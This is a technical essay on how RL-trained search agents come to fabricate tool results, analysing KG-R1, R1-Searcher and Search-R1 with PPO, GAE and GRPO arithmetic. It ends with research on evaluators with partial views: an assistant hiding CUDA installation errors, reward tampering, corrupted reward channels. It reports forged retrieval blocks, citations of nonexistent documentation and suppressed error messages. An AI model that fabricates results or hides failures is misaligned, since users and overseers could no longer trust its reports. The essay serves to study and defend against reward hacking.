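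R1-Searcher penalizes format violations, which include generating documents without a retrieval call. In the first of two training stages, correct answers get no reward. An attempt gets 0.5 for making at least one retrieval call and 0.5 for correct format, so a policy that skips the search and writes its own documents gets 0, while one that searches and follows the format gets 1. In the second stage, the reward is the F1 score of the answer, between 0 and 1, minus 2 if the format is wrong. An attempt with forged documents and a perfect answer therefore scores −1, while a wrong answer in the correct format scores 0. If the check catches every forgery, a policy can't get a higher reward by fabricating documents than by following the format.

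The paper gives the rule in words, not code, and what the check catches depends on how it is implemented. A check that only looks for a query in the attempt would miss a policy that searches once and then invents a second result. Comparing the number of queries with the number of document blocks would catch that.

If the R1-Searcher mask covers everything between document tags, it also covers forged documents, and the penalty of 2 applies only to the text around them. Training could still discourage forgery indirectly. If the policy opens a query at the same point in other attempts and scores better, the query tag becomes more likely there and the document tag less likely. Song and colleagues say their format rewards made training more stable and avoided reward hacking, but they don't report how many documents were forged before and after.

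The most useful defence is a tool log that sits outside the transcript, where the policy can't write to it. For each call, the runtime records the query, the raw reply and the positions of the tokens it inserted. Any information block with no matching log entry is a forgery, however it is worded. The developer can also build the loss mask from the recorded positions, and a reward function can read retrieved facts from the log without parsing the transcript.

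KG-R1 could have measured how often its PPO policy fabricated results by comparing the number of result blocks in the policy's transcripts with the number of requests its database server received. The server runs as a separate program, so it receives requests only for real lookups. The team already counted these requests when it measured the speed of the trained system, and found 1,127 for 256 questions, or 4.4 per question.

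### False claims outside the tags

These defences protect the result block, but a policy can misreport its findings without writing a result block itself. It might send a real query, get an error, and then state in its answer that the database names Nolan as the director. The tags would be correct and the log complete, but the statement about the database would be false.

The KG-R1 appendix contains a similar example, though it comes from the finished system and not the PPO run. The question is what "Solberg" is an instance of, and the database is built from Wikidata. The policy looks up relation P282, Wikidata's code for a writing system, and the server returns "Latin script". The policy then writes that P282 corresponds to "type.object.name" according to the API documentation, and concludes that Solberg is a human name. The server instructions in the prompt describe only the four query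 operations and do not mention P282, so the policy cited a source that didn't exist even though it had a real result. A stop string would not have caught this, because the policy wrote the sentence in its own reasoning, which is unrestricted.

The problem is harder in systems where the policy summarizes what it retrieved. *R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but has the policy write a separate block of evidence from them, and it trains on that block so that the policy learns to select and combine facts. A provenance mask correctly includes this block in training because the policy wrote it. But the mask would be the same if the policy had added a fact that none of the documents contained.

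A provenance record also can't show whether a tool result is true. In ZeroSearch's training runs, a language model other than the policy wrote the documents, so they may not have been based on any real source. The record would correctly list them as tool results, since the policy didn't write them. A reader could use it to confirm that the policy had quoted the documents accurately, even if they were false.

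## What the value critic does to the training signal

If the runtime lets a policy write its own tool results, the advantage of those tokens determines whether PPO makes them more common. The advantage combines the reward with the value critic's predictions, so a critic that predicts the same reward after invented results as after real ones could in principle encourage fabrication. Whether it can in practice depends mostly on λ, a setting in the formula for computing advantages.

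### From predictions to advantages

PPO's clipped objective, given earlier with the loss mask, multiplies each token's probability ratio $\rho_t$ by its advantage $A_t$ and limits how much changing the ratio can improve the objective. verl, the KG-R1 team's training library, sets the limit $\epsilon$ to 0.2 by default. The limit applies only in the direction that the sign of $A_t$ favours, so if earlier updates moved a token's probability the wrong way, the gradient still pushes it back.

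The reward and the critic's predictions enter this objective only through the advantage $A_t$, so the critic can influence the policy only by changing the size or sign of $A_t$.

PPO usually computes them by *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE). Let $s_t$ be the text before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ the critic's prediction from that text, and $r_t$ any reward that arrives with the token. The one-step error is

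$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. In a run that rewards only the finished attempt, $r_t$ is zero until the last token. With $\gamma = 1$, the error for every earlier token is how much the critic's prediction changed when the policy added that token. The error for the last token is the actual reward minus the critic's last prediction.

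GAE adds up the errors from token $t$ to the last token $T$, giving less weight to those further away:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with the scaling factor λ in KG-R1's reward. If λ is 0, only the token's own error counts. If γ and λ are both 1, all the errors count equally and the intermediate predictions cancel:

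$$A_t = \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \big(V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(R - V(s_T)\big) = R - V(s_t).$$

For example, if the critic predicts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 before three successive tokens and the final reward is 1, the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The first token's advantage is their sum, 0.6, which equals 1 − 0.4 and doesn't depend on the two later predictions.

Stable Lab's course page *Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE)* describes a trade-off between the two extremes of λ. Using the actual return gives an accurate but noisy estimate, while using only the one-step error gives a less noisy estimate that is affected by the critic's mistakes. Intermediate values of λ mix the two.

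### The critic as a baseline

When λ is 1, the critic's prediction serves as a *baseline*, a number that PPO subtracts from the reward. A baseline that depends only on the text before a token doesn't change the expected update for that token. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability, and the part that contains a baseline $b(s_t)$ averages to

$$b(s_t) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

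The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the policy's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds even if the critic's value estimate for $s_t$ is badly wrong.

The errors cancel in a small example where the policy invents a result in 30 per cent of attempts and does a real lookup in the other 70 per cent, with a single parameter controlling the choice. The average reward is 0.2 for inventions and 0.8 for lookups. Each invention changes the parameter by 0.7 times its advantage, and each lookup changes it by −0.3 times its advantage. Positive numbers in the table make invention more likely.

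| Critic's prediction | Update after inventing | Update after a lookup | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.14 | −0.24 | −0.126 | 0.17 |
| 0.62 (correct) | −0.294 | −0.054 | −0.126 | 0.11 |
| 5 | −3.36 | +1.26 | −0.126 | 2.12 |

On average, training discourages invention equally in every row. A bad critic only makes individual updates noisier. In the last row, a successful lookup produces an update that makes lookups less likely. Training still moves in the right direction, but only because inventions produce much larger updates that make lookups more likely. In a small batch that happened to contain few inventions, the policy would move toward invention.

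When the policy opens an invented block, the advantage of the opening token uses the critic's prediction from the text before the block. The critic has not yet processed any of the invented names, so its ability to recognise them does not affect the decision to start inventing. Its predictions after the block affect the baselines for later tokens, such as those in the answer, but those errors also average out. With γ and λ at 1, any incentive to fabricate must therefore come from the reward, not from the critic's inability to recognise fabrication.

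This argument holds only approximately for real PPO. PPO makes several passes over a batch, and after the first update the clipping depends on the sign of each advantage, which a bad prediction can reverse. verl also normalises advantages by subtracting their average over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. The subtraction removes errors that are the same across the batch, but not errors that differ from one question to another. In the row where the critic predicts 5, it restores the advantages to −0.42 and +0.18, the values the correct prediction would have given, and the division then rescales both.

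The PPO objective that Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1 divides each trajectory's total by the number of tokens the policy wrote. If the honest attempts in the example contain 7 such tokens and the fabricated ones contain 10, the baseline no longer cancels, and predictions that are too high make fabrication look somewhat better than it is. The average update still discourages fabrication unless the prediction exceeds 2.2, which should rarely happen with a critic trained on rewards between 0 and 1.

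### Failed fabrications when λ is below 1

With λ below 1, later predictions no longer cancel out of the advantage estimate, and the critic can reinforce a fabrication that led to no reward. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 before an invented result. The result resembles results that preceded good answers in earlier batches, so the prediction rises to 0.9 and stays there. But the answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.

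To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the invented block as one token, with $k$ further tokens to the end of the attempt, and set γ to 1. The block's own error is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The errors after it are zero until the last token, whose error is 0 − 0.9. The block's advantage is therefore

$$A_{\text{block}} = 0.5 - 0.9\,\lambda^k.$$

| Tokens to the end ($k$) | λ = 1 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
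| 5 | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| 12 | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 50 | −0.40 | −0.04 | +0.43 |
| 100 | −0.40 | +0.17 | +0.49 |

The advantage becomes positive once at least 12 tokens follow the block at λ = 0.95, or at least 59 at λ = 0.99. The answer in KG-R1's *Inception* example, which lists co-directors, is already longer than 12 tokens, and the finished KG-R1 system generates about 309 tokens per question on WebQSP. The penalty for the wrong answer falls mostly on the last few tokens, so training would discourage the answer's wording while reinforcing the fabrication that led to it.

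The critic should eventually learn that such blocks don't lead to reward, but a λ below 1 slows this down as well. In verl's code, the critic's target at each token is its old prediction plus the unnormalised advantage. With λ = 0.95 and 50 tokens left, the target for the text before the block is 0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83, although the attempt scored 0. With λ = 1, the target would have been 0. The critic's predictions are corrected first near the end of the text, and the correction takes further updates to reach the block.

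verl's code skips tool results when it computes advantages, so a real result adds nothing to the token count $k$, and the last token of the query gets the credit for any change the result causes in the critic's prediction. This is sensible for real lookups, but if the mask comes from tags and also covers invented blocks, the code skips those too. The last token before the block, usually the end of the query, then gets the credit for the increase from 0.4 to 0.9, so the policy learns to write queries in the places where it went on to invent the reply.

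### When real and invented results look the same

The example assumed that the critic's value estimates were wrong for a new kind of text and that more training could correct them. If the critic cannot distinguish real results from invented ones, the error lasts longer because more training does not enable it to tell them apart.

If 70 per cent of the results it encounters are real and earn 0.8 on average, and 30 per cent are invented and earn 0.2, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their weighted average:

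$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

The critic's prediction of 0.62 after a result is 0.18 too low for real results and 0.42 too high for invented ones. If every attempt contains either a real result or an invented one, the critic also predicts 0.62 before the result, so its prediction doesn't change when the result appears. With λ = 1, the final reward still gives inventions an average advantage of −0.42 and lookups +0.18. With λ = 0, both get zero. In this case, a critic that can't tell real results from invented ones weakens the training signal but doesn't push the policy towards fabrication.

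Failed lookups change this, because a critic can easily learn that the server's error messages precede low rewards. Suppose the policy makes 200 attempts. In 70 it finds a real result and earns 0.8 on average, in 30 it invents one and earns 0.2, and in 100 it gets an error and earns 0.1. Looking things up is still better than inventing, since lookups earn 0.39 on average, including the errors, compared with 0.2. The correct prediction before the policy chooses is 0.36. The critic predicts 0.1 after an error and 0.62 after anything that looks like a result, real or invented. The table gives the average advantage of each choice, and its middle column is for the case with 50 tokens after the result.

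| What happens | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy invents a result | −0.16 | +0.23 | +0.26 |
| Lookup succeeds | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.26 |
| Lookup returns an error | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| All lookups, on average | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

Training favours lookups when λ = 1 but favours invention when λ = 0.95, even though invention earns less reward. An invented result gets nearly the same credit as a successful lookup, without any risk of an error. The critic's predictions are the best possible for a network that can't distinguish real results from invented ones, so the bias persists as long as real lookups keep failing and result-like text is followed by more reward on average than an error message is.

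This is probably the most favourable version of KG-R1's explanation. If the critic can't distinguish fabricated information from retrieved information, it can make fabrication more common even when fabrication earns no extra reward. But this requires λ to be well below 1, a sizeable share of lookups to fail, and a critic that really can't tell the difference.

### How well this explains KG-R1

The first version of *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* argued instead that the critic's failure to recognise invented results made the advantage estimates unstable and caused training to collapse. This effect is a matter of noise, so it can occur at any value of λ. The same numbers give an estimate of its size. If each attempt scores either 0 or 1, with success rates of 80 per cent after real results and 20 per cent after invented ones, the advantages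 of later tokens have a variance of 0.16 even when the critic distinguishes the two perfectly. A critic that cannot distinguish them raises the variance to about 0.24, which a batch about half as large again would offset. Noise of this size would slow training, but it seems unlikely to cause a collapse by itself.

The value of λ matters a great deal in explaining the fabrication, and not only the instability. The paper mentions verl's defaults but gives no values for γ or λ. Those defaults appear to set both to 1, although we would need the team's training script to rule out a different setting. If both were 1, the critic could add noise but could not systematically favour invented results, apart from the small effects of clipping and normalisation. The policy would then have fabricated because fabrication increased its reward, because it began training with a habit of continuing past its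 queries, or because noisy updates happened to strengthen that habit.

The explanation is much more plausible if the run used a lower λ. The KG-R1 server's exact matching produces the visible failures that the mechanism depends on, and without turn rewards, a working query earned nothing until the end of the attempt. The team could test the explanation by plotting the critic's prediction just before and just after each block, separately for real and invented results. A rise after invented results in attempts that later failed would support the explanation, and no rise would count heavily against it.

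### Replacing the critic with a group

GRPO avoids the critic by sampling several attempts at each question and comparing them. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation. In the basic version, every token that the policy wrote in the attempt gets this same advantage. KG-R1's version assigns credit by turn but also takes its baseline from the group.

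The group average includes the attempt itself, but this has little effect. $R_i - \bar R$ equals $(1 - 1/G)$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the average of the *other* attempts, which the policy sampled independently. The average of the other attempts therefore acts as another baseline, and with KG-R1's groups of 16, the difference from it is multiplied by 15/16. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, but not which attempts in a group score above its average.

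The ranking within a group therefore depends entirely on the reward. Suppose that in four attempts at the *Inception* question, one looks up Nolan, one invents a result and answers Nolan, one gets an error and guesses Nolan, and one gives up. If KG-R1's retrieval bonus comes from scanning the transcript, their rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0. The real lookup and the invented result both get an advantage of +0.90, so nothing in GRPO would reduce fabrication. If the bonus comes from the server's log, the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The lookup then gets +1.41, while the invented result gets 0, the same as the guess. Song and colleagues encountered this kind of failure outside PPO when R1-Searcher fabricated documents during training without a value critic.

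GRPO removes the bias that arises when λ is below 1, because it makes no predictions partway through an attempt. Setting λ to 1 in PPO also removes this bias. In GRPO, however, if every attempt in a group invents a result and all of them score the same, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question about whether to invent results.

*SSRL* attributes GRPO's good results in search training to sampling groups of repeated attempts, but warns that this becomes expensive with a paid online search engine such as Google.

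### PPO against GRPO in other search agents

The revised KG-R1 paper says its results confirm that comparing attempts with one another is "more stable for multi-turn KG interaction". Jin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Search-R1. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5 with each algorithm and averaged the exact-match scores over the seven datasets from their masking experiment. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions.

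| Starting model | PPO, average | GRPO, average | GRPO minus PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 43.1 | 35.0 | −8.1 |
| 7B instruct | 38.5 | 39.6 | +1.1 |
| 3B base | 30.3 | 31.2 | +0.9 |
| 3B instruct | 32.5 | 33.6 | +1.1 |

GRPO learned faster in every case, which Jin and colleagues attributed to PPO's critic needing some updates to warm up. But GRPO's reward collapsed after many training steps while PPO's stayed stable, so they recommended PPO. They described the final performance of the two as comparable. That description fits three of the models, but for the 7B base model, PPO did better on all seven datasets. It led by 10.7 points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents.

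With the 3B instruct model, which KG-R1 also started from, GRPO led PPO by 1.1 points, and PPO did better on two of the seven datasets. In KG-R1, GRPO led PPO by roughly 10 points on WebQSP and 16 on CWQ when neither had turn rewards. Search training with a value critic can therefore work well on this model, and something else in the KG-R1 setup must have made PPO do so much worse there.

One possible explanation is the difference in tools. Search-R1's search engine returns three passages for almost any query, even a badly written one, whereas KG-R1's server rejects a query over one wrong letter. Real lookups therefore fail more visibly in KG-R1, so inventing a result avoids more failures. Another possible explanation is poor tuning of the PPO run. Nobody has tested both algorithms on both tools, which would distinguish between these explanations.

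Other comparisons favor GRPO. *R-Search* trained the 3B and 7B instruct models with both algorithms. Both worked well, but GRPO learned faster, reached higher rewards and generally scored better. The paper attributes the difference to an unstable critic that adds noise early in training. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with reward curves and doesn't test the critic's predictions. The paper also suggests that sparse, delayed rewards make PPO more likely to get stuck in a poor solution, which could be true even with an accurate critic.

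*SSRL* found that GRPO and related methods did better than both PPO and Reinforce++. Like GRPO, Reinforce++ has no value critic, so the critic can't be the whole reason PPO did worse. Sampling several attempts per question, which *SSRL* emphasises, is an explanation that fits the results better.

Collapse is also common enough in this kind of training that researchers plan for it. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) trained search agents with PPO or GRPO for up to 600 steps, stopping early if the reward curve collapsed. If a GRPO run collapsed, the paper's main results used the last model saved before the collapse.

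These comparisons measure answers, rewards and stability. They don't count invented results, so a developer can't use them to decide which algorithm fabricates less.

### Measuring and repairing a critic

A developer can test a critic's accuracy directly by stopping an attempt partway through, letting the policy finish it many times from that point, and averaging the rewards. That average estimates the true value of the text so far, and the developer can compare it with the critic's prediction. With rewards of 0 or 1, 100 continuations give a standard error of at most 0.05. For KG-R1, the developer would run this test after a sample of real and invented results.

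Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in *VinePPO* for language models solving mathematics problems. Their value networks ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. They then trained without a value network, estimating each step's value by sampling continuations from it, and got better results than ordinary PPO on two standard sets of problems. These models had no tools whose output they could misreport, so the finding is not direct evidence about fabrication, but it makes it plausible that the critic in the KG-R1 run was poor.

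In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) attributed PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning to a critic that started training with biased predictions and a reward signal that faded over long texts. The fading comes from the same powers of λ that let a failed fabrication keep a positive advantage. To fix these problems, they trained the critic before the policy and used different values of λ for the critic's targets and the policy's advantages. Setting λ to 1 for the critic's targets would let the critic learn about a failed fabrication at once, but the policy's advantages would stay biased until the critic had learned.

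Another approach is to count turns instead of tokens. VAGEN is a library for training agents over several turns, and its *Algorithm Configurations* documentation lists a turn-wise version of GAE and a "bi-level" version with a separate discount factor at the higher level. If the estimate treats each turn as one step, the final error has a weight of $0.95^4 = 0.81$ in the advantage of a result four turns from the end. Under the token-level method, its weight is only 0.08 for a result 50 tokens from the end. With the turn-level weight, the advantage of the failed fabrication in the earlier example would be 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.81, or about −0.23. It would be positive only if 12 or more turns remained, and KG-R1 allows at most five.

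VAGEN sets the higher-level discount γ to 0.95. Unlike a bad baseline, a γ below 1 changes the objective the policy is trained to maximise. If an honest attempt needs three more turns than one that invents its result, discounting reduces its reward to $0.95^3$, or 86 per cent, of the reward for a successful invention. Invention would then have a higher expected return whenever its success rate was more than 86 per cent of the honest rate, even with a perfect critic.

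KG-R1 offers some indirect evidence that assigning credit by turn matters far less than what the reward measures. In the revised paper, Hits@1 fell by 3.32 points on WebQSP and 1.26 on CWQ when training kept all the rewards but compared whole attempts instead of turns. It fell by more than 13 points on each when the turn rewards were removed.

Developers can also reduce noise without a critic. In the two-choice example, the baseline that minimizes noise is 0.38, which is lower than the correct prediction of 0.62 because the rarer choice produces larger updates and so gets more weight. verl's *Optimal Token Baseline (OTB)* applies this idea by weighting the rewards in a group by an estimate of how large an update each attempt produces. This makes learning steadier, but because OTB is a baseline, the reward still determines how honest and fabricated attempts rank.

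The most direct repair for fabrication is to give the critic the runtime's record of which results are real. The critic is used only during training, so it can use information that the policy won't have when deployed. In the example with 200 attempts, such a critic would predict 0.8 after real results and 0.2 after invented ones. Inventions would then have an average advantage of −0.16 and lookups +0.03 even with λ = 0, the same as with λ = 1.

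A critic with this record would still predict whatever reward the reward function assigns. If KG-R1's reward function counts invented blocks as retrieved information, an invented result followed by a correct guess receives a reward of 2, and an accurate critic would learn to predict nearly 2 after such blocks. With a low λ, PPO would then reinforce the invention sooner and with less noise than with a poor critic.

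## Why a learned evaluator may be unable to tell

A critic that doesn't receive the runtime's record has to recognise an invented result from the text alone. According to a caption in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning*, KG-R1's critic "cannot distinguish" such text from real data. That could be true for three reasons, which need different fixes.

The critic's input may lack the information needed to tell real results from invented ones. Suppose the policy invents a reply to the *Inception* question that lists only Christopher Nolan, in exactly the server's format. The transcript is then identical, character for character, to one in which the server sent that reply. Similarly, a judge that sees a policy's summary of a private medical record, but not the record itself, cannot check the blood pressure given in the summary.

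In other cases the evaluator could look the fact up but doesn't. One request to KG-R1's server would show whom the graph lists as the director of *Inception*, but a value critic only reads the transcript and outputs a number.

The evaluator may also have the relevant knowledge but not use it, because its training never required it to. A language model may have learned in pretraining that Albert Einstein was a physicist and still, as a critic, predict a high reward for a response that lists him as a film director.

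The missing input is the only limit that no larger model can overcome, because a network of any size gives the same output for identical inputs. A larger model may remember facts that a smaller one would have to look up, and may apply them better.

### The limit on accuracy

Real and invented results usually overlap without being identical, and the overlap determines how well any evaluator can separate them. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the evaluator sees the text $x$ when the result is real, and $Q(x)$ the same probability when the result is invented. The text $x$ includes the question and anything else in the evaluator's input. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is

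$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A\, \big[P(A) - Q(A)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

where $A$ can be any set of texts. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they have no text in common.

An evaluator that labels each result as real or invented is in effect choosing a set $A$ of texts to call real. With equal numbers of real and invented results, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}P(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big) \le \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}.$$

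The best possible evaluator reaches this bound by classifying a text as real whenever $P(x)$ exceeds $Q(x)$. At a distance of 0.1, its accuracy is 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

For a database, the distance depends on how well the policy guesses. Suppose the server gives one fixed reply to each query, and the policy copies the format perfectly and invents a reply that matches the server's with probability $g$. An evaluator that knew the whole database would catch every wrong reply but none of the matching ones, so the distance is $1 - g$ and the highest possible accuracy is $1 - g/2$. That is 75 per cent if half the invented replies match, and 55 per cent if nine in ten do.

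An evaluator that has memorised less will fall short of this bound, and a larger model could close some of the gap. A larger model doesn't help with a database that no evaluator could have memorised, such as last night's readings from a hospital ward. In that case, $P$ is an average over everything the database might have contained. A false but plausible reading looks just like a real one to the evaluator, and the distance can be close to zero even if every invented reading is wrong.

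Showing the evaluator an excerpt or summary instead of the full text can't raise the bound on its accuracy, because shortening the texts can't increase the distance between the real and fabricated distributions. The bound also assumes equal numbers of real and fabricated results. If 70 per cent of the results are real, an evaluator that calls everything real is right 70 per cent of the time, so high accuracy on an unbalanced sample is weak evidence that the evaluator can tell them apart.

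### How training can shrink the distance

The distance changes during training because the policy's fabrications change. Suppose the only clue is whether a reply includes a Freebase identifier, and that 60 per cent of real replies and 20 per cent of invented ones include one. The best rule is to classify a reply as real if it has an identifier, which is correct 70 per cent of the time. If a reward model applies this rule, fabrications with identifiers receive higher rewards, so training makes them more common. The table assumes that each round of training doubles the odds that a fabrication includes an identifier.

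| Round | Invented replies with identifier | Distance | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy of the original rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.27 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 55% | 55% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.07 | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 60% | 40% |

For two rounds the rule remains the best one available, but it catches fewer and fewer invented replies. From the third round on, invented replies have identifiers more often than real ones, so the old rule does worse than chance and a retrained evaluator would reverse it. A new evaluator may therefore still detect a fabrication that passes a fixed one.

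Generative adversarial networks include this retraining by design. They consist of a generator, which produces imitations, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the imitations from real data. With equal numbers of both, the discriminator's training objective for a given $x$ is to maximise $P(x)\log D(x) + Q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$, where $D(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Setting the derivative to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

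$$D^*(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x) + Q(x)}.$$

If the generator matches the real data perfectly, the optimal discriminator $D^*$ outputs 1/2 everywhere. A discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every input may therefore be working perfectly, with no difference left to detect.

PPO resembles this only loosely. Its value critic is never trained on labels for real and invented text, and it doesn't set the reward that the policy maximises. A reward that doesn't depend on identifiers doesn't directly train the policy to imitate them.

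A reward for correct answers can still shrink the distance by raising $g$. If a policy invents a result and answers from it, a correct guess gets a higher reward than a wrong one, so training favours inventing results on questions where the policy's memory is good. The fabrications that remain are then more often correct, and no evaluator can tell from the text that a correct result in the right format was fabricated. The answers may look excellent on the training questions, but the habit would cause errors later, on a database whose contents the policy doesn't know.

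The bound applies to single results, and a developer can detect more by comparing many. In round 2 of the table, no evaluator can label individual results with more than 55 per cent accuracy. But suppose the developer compares 10,000 replies known to be real with 10,000 from a policy that invents 30 per cent of its results. About 60 per cent of the real replies would have identifiers, compared with 57 per cent of the policy's, a gap of more than four standard errors. The developer could conclude that something was wrong with the policy's results but could not tell which ones it had invented.

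### Rewards that depend on a limited view

Researchers met this problem before language models used tools. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on human comparisons between short segments of behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a case from 2017 in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which gave the evaluators more information without making them better at judging robots.

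Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, gave a formal account of feedback from evaluators who see only part of what happened. The policy sees the full state of its environment, while the human evaluator sees observations that follow from the state by a fixed rule. The evaluator forms a belief $B$ about what happened and prefers, with some randomness, the attempt with the higher expected return under that belief. The training algorithm wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns to score a sequence of states $s$ by

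$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s'),$$

where $O(s)$ is what the evaluator observes and $G$ is the true return. Training then maximises how good an attempt looks on average.

In their main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. The evaluator reads only the log. If the CUDA installation fails, the true return is 5 points lower than if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. The assistant can also run the command in a way that suppresses error messages, and a hidden failure costs a further $r$ points. When the log is silent about CUDA, the evaluator believes with probability $p$ that the assistant hid a failure and otherwise that it never tried. A silent log therefore looks $p(5 + r)$ points worse than stopping, and an error message looks 5 points worse. Hiding the error looks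 better when

$$p < \frac{5}{5 + r}.$$

With $r = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, a hidden failure looks like a loss of 3 points when the true loss is 6. The assistant learns to hide errors unless the evaluator's suspicion exceeds 83 per cent. In simulations, the assistant switched between hiding and not hiding errors exactly at the formula's threshold.

Their general theorem covers policies that the evaluator rates highest but that are not truly best, provided that the truly best policies don't also look best. Compared with a truly best policy, such a policy must show at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* means the evaluator overestimates it more, which makes it look better. *Overjustification* means it gives up true return to be underestimated less. For example, a search agent might overjustify by running extra lookups that only make its transcript seem thorough.

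Modelling the evaluator better helps in some cases but not all. Lang and colleagues also tested a learning method that knew the evaluator's exact beliefs. It found the truly best policy in three of the four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the CUDA example with $p = 0.5$, the learned policy still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback on logs can show that the evaluator would value the two differently.

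An evaluator with an exact model of the policy and the environment would give each policy the right score on average, even if it couldn't tell individual cases apart. A value critic comes closer to this than a fixed reward model because it keeps training on the current policy's attempts, while the reward model isn't updated as the policy changes. The critic's error then takes the form of the averaged predictions described earlier.

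Lang and colleagues leave out systems that report their own results to the evaluator, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely reports that they are growing. A fabricated tool result is such a report. Their theorem can still cover it if the state includes both the transcript and the server's log, and the evaluator sees only the transcript. In KG-R1, though, the reward came from rules, so the theorem is more relevant to systems with a reward model or judge.

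### When the policy can change the evidence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models a policy that can change the observations the reward function receives. The observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ describes the parts of the world that matter for the task and $\Theta_t$ describes how they appear. The policy tampers with the input when it pushes $\Theta_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

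In one example, an agent on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent and the reward function both see only four squares near the agent, and the reward counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain square, a fake diamond is added to the view, as though the agent had taped a picture to its camera. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

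An agent that tapes pictures over its camera blocks its own view too. Everitt and colleagues note that this discourages tampering only when the agent and the reward function share a view. A search policy shares its transcript with the evaluator, so when it invents a reply, it loses information it might have needed. This loss matters little if the policy can guess the answer. The policy can also avoid the loss entirely by reading the real documents and misreporting them to a judge that never sees them.

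One remedy in the paper is a reward that depends on the full history of actions and observations. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, some reward of this kind avoids the problem, though it may be hard to design. In this formal setting, the history lists actions and observations separately, so a fake observation that the policy wrote would still appear as an action. A transcript stored as one string loses this distinction unless the runtime also records where each part came from.

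The most general of the three accounts concerns what an agent can learn when its reward signal may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) assumes a finite set of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. Skalse and colleagues equate the true and observed rewards with the true reward and the proxy in their definition of reward hacking. Corruption can occur without tampering. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

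If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every possible world. Each world with true reward $R$ has a mirror world with the same observed rewards but true reward $1 - R$. The agent can't tell which of the two it is in, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might suspect that the reward in the shower is corrupted, but without further assumptions, the corrupted reward could just as well be the one for baking cakes.

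Knowing that the reward may be corrupted isn't enough to solve the problem, even if only a few states are affected. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds where the agent can reach every state and most states have a decent true reward. If ten states might be corrupted and at most two are, an agent that tries to maximise the true reward can still lose 0.9 out of a possible 1 per step, because it can't find out which high rewards are false.

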